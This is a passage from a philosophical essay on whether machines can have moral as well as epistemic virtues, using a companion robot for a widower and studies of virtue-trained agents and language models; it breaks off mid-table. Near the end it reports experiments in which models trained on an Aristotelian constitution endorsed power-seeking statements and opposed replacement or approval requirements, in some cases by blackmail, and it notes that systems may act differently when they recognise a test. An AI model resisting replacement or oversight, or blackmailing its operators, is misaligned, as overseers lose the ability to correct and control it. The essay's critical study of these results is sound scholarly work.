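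She could avoid the problem by restricting her claim to virtues of finding out, such as accuracy and good memory, and excluding virtues of telling. The restricted claim is more plausible, and the MASK evidence supports it as far as reliability goes. But it leaves out a lot, because language models interact with people almost entirely by telling them things.

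## A care robot that comforts a lonely person

Kindness is a better test than honesty of whether moral virtues are harder to ascribe to machines, because honesty belongs partly to inquiry and hardly anyone classes kindness as an epistemic virtue. Suppose a companion robot spends its evenings with a man whose wife died last year. It remembers her name, asks about the garden the couple kept, notices when he hasn't eaten, and stays quiet when he doesn't want to talk. It says and does what a kind person would. Someone who denies that the robot is kind has to identify something besides behaviour that it lacks. If she also accepts the asymmetry claim, she has to explain why a machine can be accurate or careful without it.

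The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argue that a robot that comforts a lonely person can behave in a virtuous way but cannot be virtuous. Their examples include Paro, a robotic seal that homes for older people used to keep residents company during the COVID-19 pandemic. Following Aristotle, they hold that a virtuous person does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way, and they think that present and near-future AI meets none of these conditions.

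They argue that AI cannot have the right feelings because it has none. They expect defenders of moral machines to call this standard too demanding and too human-centred, so they set feeling aside and ask whether a robot could meet the other conditions. They conclude that it could not, because acting in the right way requires acting for the right reasons and understanding the circumstances, and both depend on the agent's inner life.

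### Acting from character

Constantinescu and Crisp first ask whether a robot acts at all. If a child is in the path of a car, a bystander might push the child clear on purpose, or a stone might roll down a hillside and knock the child clear by accident. A robot that pushes the child clear falls between the two. They think it would be closer to the bystander if its task were as broad as protecting children's lives and it had to work out what that required, and closer to the stone if it only followed a rule for this one manoeuvre.

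Other Aristotelians are more skeptical. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, hold that machines carry out operations, such as making a product, but do not perform voluntary actions. On this view, a machine might still have an intellectual virtue, since Aristotle counts art, the ability to make things well, as one. But Aquinas placed art in the maker, so the virtue might belong to the robot's engineers.

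Even if the robot does act, it may not act as a virtuous person does. According to Aristotle, a virtuous person knows what she is doing, chooses the action for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Constantinescu and Crisp allow that machines may soon meet the conditions about knowledge and choice. But they deny that machines have character, because character belongs to a whole life and one cannot judge it from scattered actions.

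Firmness is an odd place to draw the line, because engineers can supply a good deal of it. A robot that is as patient on the thousandth evening as on the first is in that respect steadier than most nurses. Choosing an action for its own sake looks much harder. Constantinescu and Crisp also deny that AI can act for the right reasons, which seems to take back what they had granted. Their point about character is more convincing if it means that a person's conduct towards the widower fits with how she treats her friends and bears her own disappointments. The robot has no such life for its kindness to fit into. But a program that reads mammograms has no such life either, and responsibilists think of intellectual virtue as character too, so on their view the requirement would also count against the program's intellectual virtue. A reliabilist can ignore the requirement, but only because she uses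 a different account of virtue.

### Doing right gladly

Two nurses each sit with the widower for an hour after their shifts. One would rather be at home and makes herself stay, while the other is glad to be there. Aristotle would call the reluctant nurse self-controlled ("continent" in older translations) because she does what is right but finds it painful. He reserves virtue for the person who does the same thing gladly.

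Many people would give her more credit than the other nurse, because she overcame something. But Aristotle asks which of the two is in the better condition, and for him virtue includes what a person wants and feels as well as what she does. The reluctant nurse still wants the wrong thing, and on a bad evening she may act on that desire.

One reason to require feeling is that a reluctant carer might give in to her reluctance. The robot doesn't have this problem. Like the glad nurse, it acts without a struggle, though only because it has no inclinations to struggle against. But Aristotle also thinks that a virtuous person feels as she should, as well as acting as she should, and this requirement is harder for a machine to meet. The widower's loss is a reason to be sorry for him as well as to keep him company, so a visitor who keeps him company without any sorrow has responded to only part of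 his situation.

A similar contrast exists in inquiry. New data refute a theory that two researchers have defended for ten years. One gives it up grudgingly, and the other is glad to be rid of a mistake. A reliabilist will say that both now have the same true belief. Aquinas, who thought a geometrician's mood irrelevant, would probably agree. A responsibilist can say that the grudging researcher loves her theory more than the truth, and that her thinking is continent rather than virtuous.

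But the parallel is incomplete. The researcher's reluctance does not harm the truth, whereas the widower may well be worse off if he learns that the nurse was longing to leave, because part of what he wanted was for someone to care about him. The feeling behind a kind act can matter to the person who receives it, and a belief has no such recipient. This is one of the few considerations that support the asymmetry even when we judge both kinds of virtue by motive.

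### Acting for the right reasons

Some critics deny that machines act for reasons, because a machine only follows the rules its programmers gave it. Constantinescu and Crisp think this oversimplifies systems that learn and sometimes behave in ways their makers did not predict. Their own objection is that AI systems do not act for the *right* reasons. A virtuous person's reasons have become part of how she lives, so she sees the widower's empty plate as a reason to do something without having to work out why it matters. An AI system calculates its output mathematically from its training data. They call it an artificial psychopath because it lacks moral motivation.

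Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had used a similar idea against autonomous weapons, in an argument that *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises and then disputes. They argue that even if such weapons came to make moral decisions as good as a human soldier's, deploying them would be wrong because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare the weapons to sociopathic soldiers. An army may be unable to keep every sociopath out, but recruiting them as a policy would be much worse. They think the objection can be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people do.

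They connect the argument with Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an action is morally worthy when the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right. It is right to sit with the widower because he is lonely and company helps, but the robot may well do so for some other reason. In an article published by Texas A&M (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson says that AI can produce the same decisions as people, "but the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways."

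A different causal history can't be the whole objection, since two kind people also have different histories. It matters whether the man's loneliness has the right place in that history. Suppose one company trains its robot to prolong conversations because long conversations sell subscriptions, and another trains its robot to respond to signs of distress and recovery. On most evenings the two robots behave alike. Then an old friend invites the widower to play cards on Thursdays. The first robot gives him reasons to stay home, while the second encourages him to go. The second robot's conduct depends on the features that make that conduct right, and developers can test for this dependence without settling whether the robot cares about him.

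Acting for the right reasons can mean only that the action depends on the right features of the situation, or it can also require the agent to appreciate those features as reasons. Purves and his colleagues take the more demanding view. They discuss theories on which taking something as a reason requires having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an action, or holding a consideration before one's mind, and they say that AI can do neither.

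Believing for the right reasons has the same two readings. A juror might hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty but believe he is guilty only because he has a tattoo on his neck. Her belief would be true, and she would have excellent reasons for it, but she wouldn't hold it for those reasons. The mammogram program that learned to respond to printed labels instead of tumours fails in the same way, even on the modest reading. Mr Truetemp, who has a thermometer hidden in his head, does believe for the right reasons on the modest reading, because his thoughts about the temperature depend on the temperature. He doesn't on the demanding reading, because he has no idea why he should trust those thoughts.

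Applying the demanding reading to kindness and the modest one to belief produces an asymmetry, but that choice needs a reason. Externalists argue that the modest reading is enough for knowledge, and few philosophers think it is enough for kindness. The widower's interest in the nurse's motives explains part of the difference. That explanation does not extend to every case Purves and his colleagues have in mind, since a soldier under fire probably cares little whether the enemy appreciates the reasons for shooting at him.

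*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not reliably act for the right reasons, so a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones may be morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act well. The widower might reason similarly if his other regular visitor were a nephew who hoped to inherit the house. That is a good argument for buying the robot, but it doesn't show that the robot is kind, because kindness requires goodwill and not just a lack of greed. The corresponding argument about inquiry gives more support for ascribing virtue. A program without vanity or wishful thinking may reach more truths than a person who has them, and for a reliabilist that is enough for epistemic virtue.

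### Whether anything can matter to a robot

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a reason to think no machine without feeling could meet the demanding reading. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no conscious experience. Véliz's moral zombies would give to charity, protect the weak, and insult and betray people, all without guilt, empathy or pleasure. She thinks algorithms behave like them in some ways. She argues that neither could be a moral agent because both lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain.

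Véliz gives a similar example, in which a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says that the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. For Véliz, a reason is something that matters to a moral agent, and a machine that feels nothing can at most have a list of "values" with numerical weights. She follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that belief never moves anyone to act morally without some sentiment or passion.

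She adds that a machine without moral understanding has to pursue proxies. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. The programmer can add exceptions, but the robot will still be following proxies. In the widower's case, a robot that treated tears as a failure might change the subject whenever he mentioned his wife, which would make it a very bad companion.

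If nothing can matter to a being that does not feel, as Véliz holds, then truth can't matter to it either. A responsibilist who accepts her premise must therefore deny machines both open-mindedness and kindness. This conclusion is stronger than Zagzebski needed, since she was willing not to insist that motives are emotions. A reliabilist can accept the same premise and still credit machines with accuracy.

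The other argument concerns understanding. Véliz thinks nobody understands what it is to inflict pain without having felt some pain, though it needn't be the same kind. A woman who has never given birth can still feel for one in labour. Understanding geometry requires no such experience, which suggests that moral understanding is harder for a machine than mathematical understanding. But if Véliz is right, the robot's understanding of grief is also incomplete, and understanding is one of the goods epistemic virtue aims at. Her argument therefore separates subjects that involve feeling from subjects that don't, and only partly separates moral from epistemic virtue.

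Véliz comes close to endorsing the asymmetry claim in her reply to a functionalist who asks why behaving like a moral agent is not enough. She says people no longer worry about whether a digital assistant really understands, because what happens inside it is irrelevant to whether it delivers the results they expect. Morality is different, she argues, because people who have been wronged want to know who is responsible, and if they blame the algorithm, its makers escape responsibility. The worry is sensible, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of virtue very well. A woman whose cancer a program missed also wants to know who is responsible, even though the false reading is an epistemic failure.

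Véliz also says that punishing a robot would be mere theatre, because it values nothing we could take away. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on more practical grounds that military robots that must tell friend from foe will sometimes make mistakes, so their makers have reason to build them to interpret people's blame and respond to it. Being correctable in this way would be useful, but Véliz could reply that a thermostat is correctable too.

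Her claim that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, has held up less well. Language models now change their answers when users argue with them, sometimes too readily. She could say that the model only processes the argument without feeling its force, but then her objection rests entirely on sentience, not on how algorithms behave.

Véliz finds some evidence in psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently but have little remorse or sympathy. This suggests that someone who lacks moral emotions can still be intelligent but not kind, as a defender of the asymmetry would predict. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, as Véliz acknowledges when she says that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. They can't show what a being with no feelings at all would be like. Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker,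 who thinks that all options would look the same to someone with no emotional investment. Such a person would have trouble choosing which questions to investigate as well as which people to help.

### Virtues for robots

Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, argues that robots can have virtues, but of a different sort from human ones. He starts from an objection based on Aristotle, for whom something is excellent when it achieves its purpose well. A hammer's purpose is to drive nails, and a human being's is happiness, in the sense of a flourishing life. Human virtues are the traits a person needs for such a life. A robot's purpose is whatever its makers built it for, so an excellent robot seems to be excellent only in the way a hammer is.

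Okamoto replies that robots can have "virtual virtues". Like human virtues, these serve a purpose and form a unity, since a robot needs general good judgement and not a separate program for each social situation. But virtual virtues aim at the well-being of the people the robot affects, whereas human virtues aim at the happiness of the person who has them. The care robot's kindness would exist for the widower's sake and wouldn't need to make the robot's own life go well.

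This also helps with an objection that Ryan Tonkens illustrates with a robotic clown. The clown invents new acts and treats its audience kindly, but its owners won't let it resign, because they would have no reason to build a clown that could. If it has the autonomy that virtue requires, making it keep working looks like slavery. Okamoto can answer that a robot whose virtues don't serve its own happiness doesn't need to be free to seek a happy life elsewhere.

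His account explains why the robot's excellence is more than a hammer's. The robot's purpose is human well-being, and it has to exercise judgement to achieve it. A wheelchair also exists for its user's well-being, so the difference must depend mostly on judgement. His account is a weaker answer to Constantinescu and Crisp, who can accept everything he says about virtual virtues and still say the robot only behaves in a virtuous way. On whether a robot really has a virtue, he suggests it may be enough that human evaluators accept that it appears to. The question would then be about people's willingness to ascribe virtue, and their judgements of a machine's empathy are only indirect evidence of what the machine is like.

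Epistemic virtues would change in the same way on this view. A curious person usually wants to know things for herself, while a robot's virtual curiosity would be directed at what its users need to know. If both kinds of virtue aim at other people's good, machines seem about equally able to have either. Outcome accounts of moral virtue, which drop the feeling condition altogether, tend to support a similar conclusion.

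### A sense of justice without feeling

Okamoto changes the standard for robots, whereas Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, keep a standard that the political philosopher John Rawls devised for people and argue that a machine without sentience could in principle meet it. For Rawls, a person, in questions of political justice, is anyone with two capacities. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair principles, applying them, and being moved to act *from* them, not merely in accordance with them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth having and doing in life.

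Understanding and applying principles seem to be purely cognitive. Acting from them looks harder for AI, because it resembles the condition that Constantinescu and Crisp think AI cannot meet. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading, Rawls included this requirement to exclude citizens who obey fair rules only while obedience suits them and would defect if the balance of power shifted. The problem with such citizens is that their compliance is fragile, not that they lack feeling. So someone acts from a principle if she would keep to it across the whole range of circumstances, including those where breaking it would benefit her.

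A machine could have a commitment of this kind through training, written principles or software that intercepts violations, and developers could test it more thoroughly than anyone can test a human. They might put the system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it applies the same principle. They could also examine its internal representations to see whether the principle affects its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that a system may behave differently if it recognises a test. But they think it unfair to demand a proof from machines that humans can't supply, and recall Immanuel Kant's remark that people can never be certain of their own motives.

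Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a conception of the good doesn't require feeling either. An artist who devotes her life to her work and cares nothing for her own happiness still has a view of what makes her life go well. Rawls expects people to have attachments to others, which are usually warm. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that "Valuing others does not reduce to having warm feelings toward them", and that a robust disposition to weigh other people's flourishing for its own sake could play the same role.

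This responds directly to Véliz, who thinks that beings without feeling cannot value anything. The disagreement depends partly on what a desire is. On some theories, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of it, and on others it means only being disposed to bring it about. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls's conception of the person cannot assume the first kind of theory, because it has to be acceptable to reasonable people who disagree about what a desire is. They do not claim that the second kind is correct.

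That limits how far their argument applies to the care robot. A state may be wise not to take sides on the nature of desire when deciding who counts as a citizen, but someone who wants to know whether the robot is kind has no such reason to remain neutral. Nearly all adults have Rawls's first capacity, including many who aren't especially just, so having it would not be enough to give a machine the virtue of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also deny that today's systems have either capacity, and they expect a system to acquire them only if developers deliberately design it to.

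A responsibilist could adapt their reading of "acting from" to inquiry. The contestant who wants truth in order to win would stop wanting it if the prizes went to crowd-pleasing answers, but a lover of truth would still want it. If stability across incentives is enough for a sense of justice, it should be enough for a motivation for truth. Someone who thinks it is not enough in inquiry, pointing to the registry clerk who reads out his files faithfully, can say the same about justice.

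### Kindness, justice and honesty

Most of the arguments about feeling use kindness or compassion as their example, but other moral virtues may not need feeling as much. Suppose the robot serves three residents of a care home and has two hours each evening. One resident is charming, one is rude, and one is the widower. Their needs are equal, so the robot spends forty minutes with each. The rude resident has been treated fairly, whether or not the robot is glad about it. People would probably think a human carer more just if she gave him his forty minutes despite disliking him.

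Aristotle disagrees, saying in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly. Aquinas generally holds that moral virtues involve the passions, but he makes an exception for justice. Because justice concerns what people do to one another, he thinks it can exist without passion, although joy may follow from it. Aquinas seems closer to the truth here. Motive still matters, because a carer who divides her time fairly only when inspectors are present is not just. But she lacks a steady commitment to fairness, which warmth towards the residents would not supply.

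Honesty is similar. The widower asks whether his daughter has called, and she has not. A robot that tells him so without trying to mislead him has done what honesty requires, and feeling uncomfortable would not make it more honest. Feeling may help a person decide how and when to tell him, but that is a matter of kindness.

So the premise that moral virtue requires the right feelings is too broad. It is plausible for kindness and compassion, where the other person partly needs someone to be moved by his situation, but much less plausible for justice and honesty. The asymmetry claim usually seems attractive because we compare accuracy, which needs little inner life on most accounts, with kindness, which needs the most. The difference between open-mindedness and fairness is much smaller, since both seem to need a lasting commitment and neither obviously needs warmth.

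### Practical wisdom

On another evening the widower asks whether he could have saved his wife by calling the ambulance sooner. The medical records suggest that he could. A robot trained to be honest has reason to say yes, and one trained to be kind has reason to reassure him. Deciding what to tell him takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis* and Aquinas called prudence. Aristotle thinks young people lack it, because the ability to see what a situation requires comes from experience of particular cases.

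Aristotle, like Aquinas after him, classes practical wisdom as an intellectual virtue but thinks nobody can have it without good character. He says that moral virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes the steps towards it right.

If Aristotle is right, at least one intellectual virtue, practical wisdom, is no easier for a machine than moral virtue, because it requires moral virtue. It also lacks the other features that were supposed to make epistemic virtues easier to ascribe. There is no agreed set of right answers, and Constantinescu and Crisp point out that a moral decision, unlike a game of chess, does not end in a clear win or loss from which a program could learn. They think a machine can have at most the appearance of practical wisdom, because real practical wisdom draws on a person's first-person knowledge of her own life.

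Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, nearly reverse the asymmetry. Aristotle distinguishes natural virtue, which they understand as a set of good habits, from full virtue, which adds practical wisdom. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse explains the difference by comparing morally mature adults with nice adolescents, who want to do the right thing but cannot always tell what it is. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could manage the moral achievement of acting like a nice teenager, because good habits are regular and a program can learn regularities. They deny that it could have practical wisdom, which is an intellectual achievement.

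Their reason is that no rule specifies the wise thing to do in every situation, apart from "do what the wise person would do". A trained system can act only on patterns in its examples or on rules from its makers. They mention DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which was trained on 19 rules and followed them fairly well, but could not decide between them when they conflicted. If engineers train the robot on one set of examples of honesty and another of kindness, it still needs a way to decide which should prevail when the widower asks about the ambulance. Engineers could supply a third set of examples for such conflicts, but Groff and Symons ask whether that training would itself need ranking against others.

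People face the same regress, and Groff and Symons stop it by holding that practical wisdom is a power that does not reduce to regular sequences of any kind. They acknowledge that this commits them to an Aristotelian metaphysics and that their argument will not be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians. Without that metaphysics, the claim that practical wisdom follows no statable rule is a much weaker objection to machines having it, because modern systems don't work only from statable rules either. A mammogram program can recognise a tumour although nobody could write down a rule for doing so, and someone might similarly learn to weigh honesty against kindness from many cases, as Aristotle thinks people do.

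Groff and Symons also judge the two virtues by different standards. They credit the machine with good habits because of how it behaves, even though they say that good character in humans includes having the right emotions. For practical wisdom, they require the actual ability and don't accept behaviour that resembles it. If they applied one standard to both, the machine would either lack good character because it has no feelings or be a candidate for practical wisdom because of the decisions it makes. They have therefore not shown that practical wisdom is harder for machines than kindness, though they give reasons to doubt that it is easy.

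Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that leading language models can identify the morally relevant features of new cases and weigh them more consistently across different wordings than typical human subjects do. But they also cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, in which models' moral reasoning was rated as good as people's or better when the important features of a case were clear, and worse when they were not. Practical wisdom is largely a matter of noticing those features. A model may reason well once it is told that the widower is asking for forgiveness and not for a medical opinion, but it still depends on someone else to notice this.

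A defender of the asymmetry claim can treat practical wisdom as an exception, with some justification, since Aquinas says that prudence shares its subject matter with the moral virtues. But the exception is large, because many of the questions people bring to a companion, a doctor or a chatbot are about what to do, and an excellent answer takes practical wisdom as well as accurate information.

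## Artificial agents whose moral virtue is scored by results

Most objections to calling a care robot kind concern its inner life, since it feels nothing and perhaps nothing matters to it. Many of these objections are irrelevant if moral virtue is judged by outcomes. Driver gives the best-known account of this kind in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), where she defines a moral virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, meaning that it does more good than not in the actual world.

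Driver's argument starts from "virtues of ignorance". According to *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007), she thinks that a modest person must reliably underestimate her own worth, and that a blindly charitable person must not know what other people deserve. People admire both, although both are mistaken about something. If these traits are virtues, moral virtue can't always require practical wisdom, or even an accurate view of one's own situation. Driver concludes that the virtues have in common that their effects are good.

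*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* quotes her as allowing that generosity may typically need a desire to benefit others, although virtue in general needs no such state. Kindness may be like generosity, so her account doesn't automatically make the care robot kind, but it does allow a machine without motives to have some moral virtues.

### The moral counterpart of reliabilism

*On the Limits of Virtue Epistemology* describes a "consequentialist conception" of intellectual virtue as a stable disposition to reliably acquire epistemic goods such as true belief. This view is reliabilism, and its definition is very close to Driver's if one replaces the epistemic goods with good results in general.

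For anyone who holds both views, neither epistemic nor moral virtue requires awareness or feeling. Two premises of the argument for the asymmetry claim therefore no longer support it, and only the premise about measurement can still show that machines come closer to epistemic virtue.

In *The Conflation of Moral and Epistemic Virtue* (2003), Driver argues that moral and epistemic virtues differ in the kind of good they produce, and that attempts to distinguish them by their characteristic motives fail. Carter and Church, in *On Epistemic Consequentialism and the Virtue Conflation Problem*, take her to mean that moral virtues promote other people's well-being, while epistemic virtues produce epistemic good for whoever has them. They argue that drawing the line this way leads to absurd results.

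A program that reads mammograms gains no knowledge for itself, unless a risk score counts as a belief, but its accuracy greatly benefits patients. On this reading of Driver, that accuracy would be a moral virtue rather than an intellectual one. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a defender of the outcome account probably has to count true beliefs as epistemic goods no matter who holds them.

### A helpful trait with a bad motive

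Many people doubt that a trait can be a virtue if its owner means harm. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* describes a case in which the devil keeps trying to hurt a woman called Sarah, but God intervenes every time and makes her better off. The devil seems vicious even though his efforts systematically benefit her. In a more ordinary case, Kant's grocer never cheats his customers, but only because honesty is good for business.

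Driver could answer the devil case by borrowing Sosa's idea of aptness, since Sarah does well because of God and not because of any trait of the devil's. But this reply doesn't help with the grocer, because his honesty does protect his customers.

*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* offers a compromise in which consequences determine which dispositions a society should encourage. Someone who works on a cure for cancer out of envy of a colleague deserves the reward if he finds it. But a person has a virtue only if she acts for the reasons that make the disposition worth encouraging. On this view, someone who would harm others whenever it paid is vicious, even if it never pays. Someone who pursues her own interests only in ways that don't harm others is decent, and someone who helps others because it is good for them is virtuous.

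Applied to machines, the compromise distinguishes whether a robot's dispositions are valuable from whether the robot is virtuous, two questions that people often confuse. A hospital choosing a care robot can judge by their effects whether its dispositions are worth having on the ward. But the compromise requires a motive before the robot can be called virtuous, and the asymmetry claim is about this second question.

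The objection is weaker against machines than against people in one respect. The devil has a bad motive and the grocer has a selfish one, but a machine may have no motive at all. The examples show that bad motives can spoil a good trait, but not that a trait needs a motive to be a virtue. People who accept Driver's account will say that a good trait with no motive behind it is still a virtue.

Responsibilists raise much the same objection to reliabilism with the example of a prize contestant who wants the truth only to win. We may judge the contestant less harshly than the devil, since the contestant wishes nobody ill. But the grocer is the contestant's exact counterpart, so it would be arbitrary to grant the contestant a virtue and deny the grocer one.

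### Courage, generosity and honesty on an island

Stenseke (2022) described the work in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* as the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents in moral simulations. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone suffers because each person acts in their own interest.

The agents live on a central island without food. Each day they cross a bridge to one of four other islands, and food grows on only one of these at a time. An agent that falls off a bridge drowns unless another rescues it, and an agent that runs out of food starves. Agents can ask one another for the location of the food, a rescue, or a share of supplies.

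Three numbers between −1 and +1 represent each agent's honesty, courage and generosity. An agent with honesty above 0 tells others where the food is if it knows, and one with honesty below 0 lies. An agent with generosity above 0 gives food to beggars. An agent tries to rescue another agent from drowning if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, which is a random number between −1 and +1. A stronger current makes it more likely that both drown.

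Stenseke modelled courage on Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes, here cowardice and recklessness. His rules make it possible to calculate the best point between them. The chance of a successful rescue is (1 − current) ÷ 2, so an attempt loses as many lives as it saves, on average, when the current is 0.

| Courage of every agent | Rescue attempts | Fallen agents saved | Rescuers drowned | Net lives saved |
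|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (always ignores the call) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| +1 (always attempts a rescue) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The best level of courage, measured in lives, is exactly in the middle, and a population of heroes does no better than a population of cowards. If lives were the only good at stake, Driver's account would have to treat both extremes alike, although most people would admire the heroes far more. The heroes' motives may explain that admiration.

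After an agent responded to a request, a learning rule adjusted the relevant number according to whether the agent's reward had gone up or down. Stenseke called the reward "eudaimonic", after Aristotle's word for flourishing, and tried several versions. Selfish agents gained by keeping their food and staying out of the water. Other agents gained when their neighbours praised them and lost when their neighbours blamed them. Another group's reward combined selfish and selfless elements. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a "moral exemplar", another agent with the same kind of reward and more of it.

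Each simulation had 100 agents and ran for 1,000 days. These are average death rates over ten runs, where lower is better.

| Reward | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None, so no learning | 2.45 | (not applicable) |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Selfish agents died most often, and copying the most successful of them made things worse. Agents that sought praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, and the gap was smaller than the usual variation between runs without learning. Stenseke attributes this to neighbours praising every rescue and gift, which encouraged recklessness and self-sacrifice. The table of rescues suggests how much harm this could do. Like a language model trained on its graders' approval, these agents learned to do what others praised, which differed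 from what was good for them.

Because the agents learn from outcomes, a critic could say that the model is really consequentialist. Stenseke replies that outcomes only shape the agents' character, which then produces their actions. Driver doesn't need this defence because she judges character by its results. On her account, the number that represents courage in the most successful agents could plausibly count as a very simple moral virtue.

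These agents are still weak candidates for moral virtue. Each kind of request involves only one virtue, so honesty and generosity never conflict and the agents have no use for practical wisdom. Stenseke admits this, and also that a death rate leaves out values such as equality, freedom, respect and justice. The agents also had no access to the death rate, which Stenseke chose as his measure of a good society.

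### Language models trained on Aristotle

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models with Constitutional AI, a method based on a written list of principles called a constitution. A model first answers a request, such as one for help stealing a wallet. A model guided by the constitution then criticises and rewrites the answer, and the researchers train on the rewritten version.

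They compared three constitutions. The "virtuous" one, drawn from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, tells the model to deliberate for itself, tell the truth, deal justly with people and respect its own worth. The "subordinate" one, drawn from Aristotle's account of the natural slave in the *Politics*, tells the model to take its goals from human authorities. The "generic" one asks for helpful and harmless answers. As a check, two other language models rated the unlabelled texts, and both rated the virtuous constitution as reflecting Aristotle's ethics well and his account of the natural slave poorly.

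The smallest model initially gave unsafe answers to 96 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests. All three constitutions made it much safer. The virtuous version was about as safe as the generic one and safer than the subordinate one, which was easier to persuade to help with harmful projects.

The ranking reversed when the researchers tested the models' attitudes to power and oversight. They asked the models whether they would say each of 779 statements, such as one about gaining as much influence as possible. Virtuous models endorsed the largest number of worrying statements and subordinate models the smallest. Further training on the virtuous constitution increased this tendency. The researchers also had larger models play an office assistant that learns from its inbox that the organisation plans to replace it or require approval for its actions. Virtuous models opposed such plans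 more often than subordinate ones.

The title claims more than these results establish. The office test counted both blackmail and asking the organisation to reconsider as acting against its decision, but few people would call an employee dangerous for asking. The virtuous constitution also calls for much of the behaviour the tests found. It tells the model to use its own judgement about instructions and to resist being shaped by reward signals. Its preamble describes helping humans as commendable insofar as doing so exercises the model's own virtues. Okamoto's "virtual virtues", which serve the people a robot affects, would need a different constitution and might give different results.

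For Driver, whether the trained dispositions are virtues depends on their actual effects. A small model's wish to be free of monitoring harms nobody, and its refusal to help with weapons does some good. In a system powerful enough to escape control, the same independence could be disastrous. The outcome account must then say that the same disposition is a virtue in a weak system but may be a vice in a strong one. This sounds odd, though reliabilists accept something similar when they say that good eyesight is a virtue in daylight but not in fog.

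A virtue should also carry over to situations outside its training. A companion study, *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested this with four constitutions: virtuous, subordinate, consequentialist (judge by results) and deontological (follow moral rules). The researchers trained some models on many kinds of harmful request and others on harassment or illegal acts alone. After the broad training, the virtuous model was the safest. Narrow training also made every model safer on kinds of request it had not seen, reducing unsafe answers by at least 56 percentage points. But after training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was safer overall than the virtuous one.

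So training in one area of morality does carry over to others, which is some evidence of a general disposition. The study gives less evidence that the disposition is specifically Aristotelian. The virtuous models agreed with statements typical of virtue ethics, as intended, but so did the model they started from.

### Whether training is habituation

Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. Zagzebski likewise defines a virtue as an acquired excellence, distinct from natural gifts. A defender of machine virtue can point out that training also strengthens dispositions through repetition.

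Stenseke's agents come fairly close to what Aristotle describes, because the results of their actions strengthen or weaken their tendency to act that way. But some got their virtues differently. When an agent died, a new one usually replaced it with the average of two other agents' virtues, and agents with exemplars copied another agent's numbers. An agent could therefore copy in one step the same level of courage that another had developed through long practice. Zagzebski would have to deny that the copying agent has the virtue, but Driver would not, because both agents will rescue the same people.

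The language models practised less than the island agents did. In the main experiments on the small model, a larger model criticised and rewrote its drafts, and the small model learned from the corrections, like a pupil copying out a teacher's version of her essay. The larger models in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* learned from answers they had revised themselves, which is more like practice, although they practised what to say rather than how to act. Zagzebski also requires a virtue to be deep and enduring. It is doubtful how deep any of these characters went, because the same study turned a generic model towards independence or obedience with further rounds of training.

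Aristotle says that moral virtue comes from habit and intellectual virtue mostly from teaching, which favours the asymmetry claim. If training on corrected text is more like teaching than habit, a language model has had an education suited to intellectual virtues but not to moral ones. But Zagzebski thinks people acquire both kinds in much the same way, and training that involves acting and learning from the consequences would be closer to habit.

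Reliabilists do not require that a virtue be acquired through practice, because they define a virtue by the truths it yields rather than by its history. Sosa counts good eyesight as an intellectual virtue, though nobody practises to acquire it. Requiring practice makes sense if a virtue is something for which its owner deserves credit, since people can take credit for effort but not for being born with good eyes. The outcome account drops the requirement because it also defines a virtue by its results, and a trait that a developer installs quickly can benefit people as much as one that took years to form.

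### Eighty-eight approvals or seventy-one

If neither kind of virtue needs motives, feelings or a history, the only remaining asymmetry is the standard of success. Reliabilists count a true belief as a success, and examiners often agree on what is true but less often on what is good.

Suppose a language model answers 100 moral questions from the families of hospital patients, such as whether to tell a frightened man that he is dying. A panel of nurses approves 88 of the answers, and a panel of lawyers approves 71 of the same 100. We can't tell from these totals how many answers the panels disagree on.

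| Answers out of 100 | If the panels disagree as little as possible | If they disagree as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels approve | 71 | 59 |
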